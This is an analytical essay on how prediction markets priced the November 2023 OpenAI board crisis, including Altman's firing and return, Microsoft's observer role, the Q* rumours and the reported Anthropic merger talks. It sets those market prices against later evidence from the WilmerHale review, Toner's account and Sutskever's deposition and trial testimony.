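Manifold's *How many OpenAI employees who were not among the first 505* covered how many of the 265 or so employees who had not signed the letter by the time it leaked would still be at OpenAI a year later. The last available prices implied a 52% chance that at least four-fifths would stay and a 28% chance that between three-fifths and four-fifths would. Only 11 people traded, and the market's resolution is missing. Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s leadership is in upheaval, but overall turnover looks shockingly low* compared the letter's signatories with public employment data in the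 autumn of 2024 and found that few had left. Most of the 265 eventually signed, but the finding also covers the first 505 signatories, who may have been more likely to stay, so it doesn't show how the market should have resolved.

Microsoft never got a voting seat. On 29 November OpenAI announced that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer, a role Microsoft gave up in July 2024. Meyer (2024), in *It's for the best that Microsoft and Apple won't be observing OpenAI's board meetings*, quoted the letter in which Microsoft said the role was no longer necessary because the new board had made "significant progress". Meyer pointed to another likely reason, that competition authorities in the EU, Britain and the United States were examining such partnerships. The Information guessed that Microsoft had less need to watch the board once Altman was firmly in charge. These explanations could all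 be true, and Microsoft was unlikely to mention the competition authorities in its letter.

Manifold's one-year market counted observers as members. The creator added this rule to the description after someone asked about the January version, apparently once Microsoft already had an observer role. Until July 2024, the market could still have resolved YES without Nadella, Scott or Horvitz ever having a vote, if Microsoft had made one of them its observer and kept him there until November. Apple was about to send Phil Schiller, a senior executive, as an observer too. If that plan had survived, he would have counted as a "member" of the board, although a reader who saw only the market's title would have taken YES to mean that he was a director. OpenAI decided to have no observers, so the rule made no difference.

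Two other Manifold markets touched on the relationship. *Will OpenAI have another public board issue before 2025?* had 19 traders and stood at 22% at some point after the July withdrawal. Its creator posted news of the withdrawal as an update but evidently didn't count it as the "conflict or scandal" that would resolve the market YES. *8) The Microsoft/OpenAI relationship will begin to fray*, with 62 traders, resolved YES in December 2024. It copied a prediction by the Forbes columnist Rob Toews, and its creator had promised to resolve it according to how Toews graded his own prediction.

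### What reporters had named first

Reporters had raised most of these possibilities before there were markets on them. The Information reported on Saturday that the directors would have to leave if Altman returned, and Kalshi and Metaculus opened their questions about departures on Monday. While Murati was still interim chief executive, The Information also reported that Microsoft might take a board seat or a nonvoting observer role. Microsoft got the observer role about ten days later.

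The most specific forecast came from the journalist Kara Swisher at 4:08 pm Eastern on Tuesday, about nine hours before the deal. Swisher (2023) expected Altman to return as chief executive, with a new, larger board that kept "maybe one" of the current directors. Altman did return, and D'Angelo was the one director who stayed. The new board began with only three people but grew within a year, as Swisher had predicted. Swisher named Taylor as one of the people helping Altman's side, but not as a future director. Swisher also wrongly thought Microsoft was likely to get board seats, perhaps two.

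That mistake lasted about a week. After the deal, The Verge reported that Microsoft and Altman both wanted seats on a nine-member board. On 29 November, hours before OpenAI's announcement, *OpenAI’s ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company’s rivals* (Meyer, 2023) relayed reports from The Information and Reuters that neither Microsoft nor any other investor would get a seat.

Reporters learned of the March appointments almost as late as traders did. *OpenAI Board Reappoints Altman and Adds Three Other Directors*, by Mandaro, Mascarenhas and Palazzolo, reported them on the day they were made, when OpenAI was already preparing to announce the names. The press reported Apple's planned observer role only about a week before the plan was dropped in July.

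## Could the markets tell why Altman was fired?

Manifold's users also bet on why the board had fired Altman, although its announcement had said little beyond the complaint about his candour.

A motive is harder to bet on than an event, partly because one decision can have several causes. Directors may distrust a chief executive for a year, be alarmed by a particular incident, and act when they do because the executive's allies have left the board. All three explanations would be true, and each director may weigh them differently. Nobody has the standing to settle the question either, since the directors know their own reasons but have an interest in defending their decision, and the fired executive has a reputation to protect.

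The truth also doesn't have to come out by any set date. Suppose traders think a theory has a 60% chance of being true and that, if it is, proof has a 30% chance of emerging before the market closes. If the creator will resolve the market NO unless proof emerges, the price should be 0.60 × 0.30, or 18%. Someone who reads that price as the chance that the theory is true will underestimate the traders' confidence in it by a factor of more than three.

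People at OpenAI had reasons to keep quiet. Fortune (2024) described non-disparagement agreements under which former employees would lose their equity if they criticised the company.

The bets on why Altman was fired were on Manifold, and real-money markets mostly didn't cover the question. CoinDesk wrote that people on Polymarket were betting on why he had left, but the contracts it described were all on events, such as whether he would sue OpenAI or announce a new company by 24 November (24 cents early on the Monday).

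### Many answers, one story

Anyone could add an answer to the largest of these markets, which had Ṁ1.7 million in bets by early December. Some users didn't check whether their answer was already there, and others added one that barely differed from an existing answer, such as "for being dishonest" beside "for being manipulative". Scott Alexander, in the survey on Astral Codex Ten, thought that for a time readers could learn nothing from the result. People joked that the market's tangled price chart showed how crazy the situation at OpenAI was, but Alexander concluded that it is hard to design a prediction market for a "why" question.

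How much harm duplicates do depends on the type of market. Here are some invented prices for three wordings of one story and a single rival:

| Answer | Sum-to-one market | Independent-answers market |
|---|---|---|
| Altman tried to remove Toner | 25% | 75% |
| Altman wanted Toner off the board | 25% | 75% |
| Altman manoeuvred against Toner | 25% | 75% |
| The board and Altman disagreed about AI safety | 25% | 25% |

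Traders in both markets believe the same thing. In the sum-to-one market, the story about Toner looks no more likely than the dispute over safety until the reader notices that three of the answers tell that story and adds them up to 75%. Bettors there also have to guess which wording the creator will pick. In the independent-answers market, each wording shows the full 75%, and the duplicates only clutter the page. But readers can't add those prices, which would total 225%. If the three answers were different reasons instead of rewordings, the chance that at least one was true could be anything from 75% to 100%.

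The creator of the big market promised to resolve every true answer as true, which fits the independent type. Alexander objected that this rewards vagueness. A vague claim is at least as likely as a precise one that implies it, so "Altman misled the board" should never have a lower probability than "Altman misled the board about Toner", although it tells the reader less. Someone had already entered the board's phrase about candour as an answer, and the creator had to disqualify it.

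Alexander preferred a short list of mutually exclusive answers, including "Other", that only the market's creator could add to. A second Manifold market worked this way, and he found it much easier to read. Its traders plainly thought it more likely that Altman had tried to oust a director than, for example, that OpenAI had discovered artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most human work.

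A fixed list of answers fails when the story changes, as Alexander acknowledged. The newsletter writer who reviewed Manifold's markets on 18 November reported that AI risk seemed to be the best guess at the reason, though nobody knew who had been on which side. A creator who drew up a fixed list that day would have had little reason to include Toner's place on the board. Once that story came out, traders who believed it would have had to buy "Other", and a market with "Other" at 80% would have been correct without identifying the reason. The creator can revise the list or open a new market, but then the early and late prices are for different questions.

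As far as Alexander could tell, the second market also let its creator divide the payout between answers. If the creator decided that the firing was 90% about ousting a director and 10% about AGI, the two answers would pay out in those proportions. This handles mixed causes well, but it makes the price ambiguous. A price of 80% could mean that traders were 80% sure an answer was the whole reason, or that they were quite sure it would receive 80% of the payout.

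### What traders came to believe

The only percentage that survives from the early betting on the reasons is 23%, which a commenter on LessWrong quoted. It was the market's probability that "a significant factor" in the firing was that Altman had tried to compromise the directors' independence by sending staff an email "reprimanding" Toner. The comment is undated, but it cites a press report on the email that apparently came out on 21 November. The commenter thought the motive made sense but found it odd that the board would then complain about candour rather than an attack on the company's governance.

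By 4 December the doubts had gone, and the top answers in the big market were all versions of the claim that Altman had manipulated the directors to get rid of Toner, except for one that the truth would never come out. Alexander called this a firm conclusion but gave no percentages. The final rulings on both markets about why Altman was fired are missing.

In a comment of 22 November, reposted on a software developer's blog (Willison 2023), the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that expelling Toner would have given Altman a temporary majority on the board. He could have used it to appoint a friendly director, then more, until he controlled the only body that could fire him. Altman and Brockman held two of the board's six seats, so without Toner they would have needed only Sutskever's vote for a majority of the remaining five. Gwern thought both sides knew this and had therefore been unable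 to agree on any new directors.

The main rival theory came from Reuters. *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough* (Hetzner, 2023) relayed the agency's report on 23 November that staff had warned the board of a dangerous advance before it removed Altman. The advance was a model called Q* (pronounced "Q-star") that could solve some mathematical problems. According to Alexander, Manifold's traders thought that Q* existed but was not a breakthrough and had nothing to do with the firing.

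Even the markets about Q* alone, which did not involve the firing, were hard to resolve. Manifold's *Is OpenAI's Q\* real?* required proof that the specific model in the Reuters story could solve problems that GPT-4 could not, or do the same work with far fewer resources. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that was much better at mathematics, and some traders wanted the market resolved YES. Reuters had linked Q* to a project called Strawberry, and other reports had linked Strawberry to o1, but OpenAI had not confirmed the connection. In May 2025 the market was still open at 87%, with 140 traders, and its creator expected an ambiguous resolution.

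Manifold's *Will OpenAI Release a Chatbot Using the Q\* Algorithm in 2024* had resolved NO. If o1 was the product of Q\*, that ruling is hard to reconcile with the 87%. Another Manifold market, *Does OpenAI's Q\* 'breakthrough' represent a significant advance in AI capabilities?*, was to resolve according to "the opinion of the AI safety community". One trader replied that this community was not the best authority on capabilities. Someone also asked whether Q\* had to have been related to the firing, and the creator said no and edited the title. The ruling on that market is missing.

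### What came out later

In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which a committee of the new board had hired. The firm concluded that the firing came from a breakdown in trust between Altman and the previous board. It ruled out concerns about product safety, the pace of development and the company's finances as causes, and found that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. According to CoinDesk, a leaked memo from the weekend of the crisis also denied that the decision was a response to malfeasance or to the company's safety practices. The review supports the traders on Q*. It is less useful on Toner, because "a breakdown in trust" fits almost any explanation involving the directors and Altman.

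Toner gave her own account on a podcast in May 2024. ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims ‘toxic atmosphere’ and ‘outright lying’ prompted Altman coup* reported her claims that Altman had been untruthful with the board on several occasions and that two executives had given the directors evidence of what they called psychological abuse. The directors had been discussing his dismissal since October 2023. Toner said Altman had also lied to other directors to push her off the board, but she described this as further damaging their trust when they were already seriously considering firing him.

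OpenAI rejected this version. Taylor, the chairman, pointed to WilmerHale's findings and said he was disappointed that Toner kept returning to the subject. Altman said he disagreed significantly with her recollection of events.

The most detailed evidence comes from Sutskever's deposition in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which was taken on 1 October 2025 and became public about a month later. Sutskever had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors (D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley), most likely at D'Angelo's request. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever thought the board should fire Altman. He had been considering this for at least a year, but had not thought it feasible until a series of departures left the board without a majority that was obviously friendly to Altman.

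In the deposition, Sutskever also recalled that an article Toner published in October 2023 had praised Anthropic, a rival AI company. He said he had discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and had at one point supported the idea. This fits Gwern's vote count, in which Sutskever's vote was decisive.

Much of the memo was second-hand. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever did not check her stories with the other people in them because it "didn't occur" to him. He later said that he had learned the importance of first-hand knowledge, and that an inexperienced board had rushed the process. These admissions weaken the memo as evidence of how Altman behaved, but they matter less to why the directors fired him, which depends on what they believed at the time. An answer like "for being dishonest" mixes Altman's behavior with the directors' beliefs, since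 it could be their real reason and still be unfair to him.

According to TechYes' *Highlights musk v altman openai* (2026), the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence before the trial, including partial depositions of Toner, McCauley, Murati and Altman. In May 2026 Sutskever repeated his main claims in court. He said that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that Murati testified by video that Altman had undermined her and had not always told the truth.

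The witnesses had interests on both sides. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers used the testimony of Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility. But Sutskever valued his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, which gave him a reason not to damage the company. The case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its non-profit mission, so a verdict would not settle why the board had fired Altman.

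The traders of December 2023 were right that the struggle over Toner's seat was part of the reason Altman was fired, but probably wrong to treat it as nearly the whole reason. Sutskever's doubts were at least a year old, and the executives' complaints concerned how Altman managed people. On a question about "a significant factor", the Toner answer should resolve YES. In the market with mutually exclusive answers, a fair creator would have had to resolve partly, perhaps mostly, to a long loss of trust.

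### Did the board try to merge with Anthropic?

Traders on another Manifold market bet on a rumour that the directors had tried to merge OpenAI with Anthropic after firing Altman. Alexander thought the idea made some sense because safety advocates generally want fewer leading AI companies, and a board whose staff were about to leave might have tried to salvage something. But traders seemed to think it hadn't happened. This report lacks the market's price, exact wording and resolution.

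News outlets had already cited sources for the merger offer to Anthropic. On 21 November, CoinDesk's *FTX-Backed Anthropic’s CEO Declined OpenAI's Merger Offer* (2023) relayed a report in The Information that the board had offered a merger and Altman's job to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and that he had turned down both. The Information cited a person with direct knowledge and added that it was unclear whether the offer had led to any serious discussion. *OpenAI board ‘approached Anthropic CEO about merger’* (2023), an agency story published by TechCentral, also cited sources who said the board had approached Amodei.

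Sutskever's deposition confirms that talks took place. He recalled that on the Saturday or Sunday after the firing, Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. The directors then held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Amodei and his sister Daniela. Anthropic's side was excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks were "extremely" brief. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea, but he remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive", especially Toner, who was the most supportive.

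Sutskever testified that he did not know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition* went further than his testimony when it wrote that he had identified Toner as suggesting the merger. It also quoted Toner's reply, in which she denied making the call happen and disputed that the other directors had supported a merger, but did not deny that there had been a call. At the trial, Sutskever again confirmed that the directors had met with Anthropic about the proposal.

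If the question was whether the board had discussed a merger, the traders were wrong. If it was whether the board had proposed one, the press reports of November 2023 support YES, but the sworn testimony doesn't settle it. Traders may also have thought the story fairly likely but sold YES shares because they expected that nobody would confirm it before the market closed. Sutskever's confirmation took almost two years.

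Polymarket's contract was easier to judge. According to Struct, it paid YES only if the two companies officially announced a merger agreement by the end of 2023. It drew 18 traders and $15,000. Secret talks that came to nothing could not affect the result, so the result could not show what the directors had tried to do.

### Betting on a verdict

Some questions about the firing would have been hard to answer even if every document had been public. By September 2024, Manifold's *In a year, will we think that Sam Altman leaving OpenAI reduced AI risk?* had 526 traders, Ṁ200,000 in bets and a probability of 20%. The creator planned to poll people they considered trustworthy, with two options, "reduced" and "increased", and resolve the market according to the majority. The creator clarified that the market covered the whole chain of events the firing set off, even if Altman returned.

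Traders were therefore forecasting the majority view in a group that the creator had not yet chosen. The market would resolve NO whether 45% of the group thought the firing had reduced the risk or nobody did. When traders asked who would be in the poll, the creator said they might survey people at Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley. One trader seemed to agree with the case for NO but sold Ṁ1,213 of NO shares, explaining that they didn't know whom the creator would ask. Another asked whether "AI risk" meant only extinction or also everyday harms, since the firing might have reduced one and increased the other.

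The traders disagreed mainly about what would have happened if the board had not fired Altman. YES buyers argued that the directors had been losing control anyway, and that a public fight at least drew regulators' attention and made it easier for others to speak up. NO buyers thought that a more patient board could have built a better case, and that the firing had strengthened Altman and set much of the technology industry against safety advocates. Judging by the order of the comments, the price was about 32% in the winter after the crisis and had fallen to 15% or less by late spring, when several safety researchers left OpenAI.

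Alexander also leaned towards the pessimists. The best case Alexander could make for the board was that Altman would otherwise have taken it over and turned OpenAI into an unrestrained for-profit company. OpenAI completed a for-profit conversion in October 2025 anyway, which weakens the argument, although nobody can know what Altman would have done with a board of his choosing in 2023. The market was due to close in November 2024. Its resolution and any record of the poll are missing.

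Manifold's *Is the "Game of Thrones" theory of what happened at OpenAI broadly accurate?* is open until 2028. Under this theory, which comes from a Reddit post, the firing was a sensible tactical move by Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, who got what they wanted and were the main winners. The market had 18 traders and stood at 26% in a copy from February 2026.

One trader thought the theory might be right except for the claim that the board got what it wanted, and asked whether to bet YES or NO. The creator replied that it depended on which details were wrong and how. One commenter noted that the directors could have regretted their methods and still have won, if winning meant leaving OpenAI with an independent board. They also warned that bettors might have "very different ideas" of the story. For example, someone betting NO might accept everything about the manoeuvring and reject only the claim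 that the directors had won.
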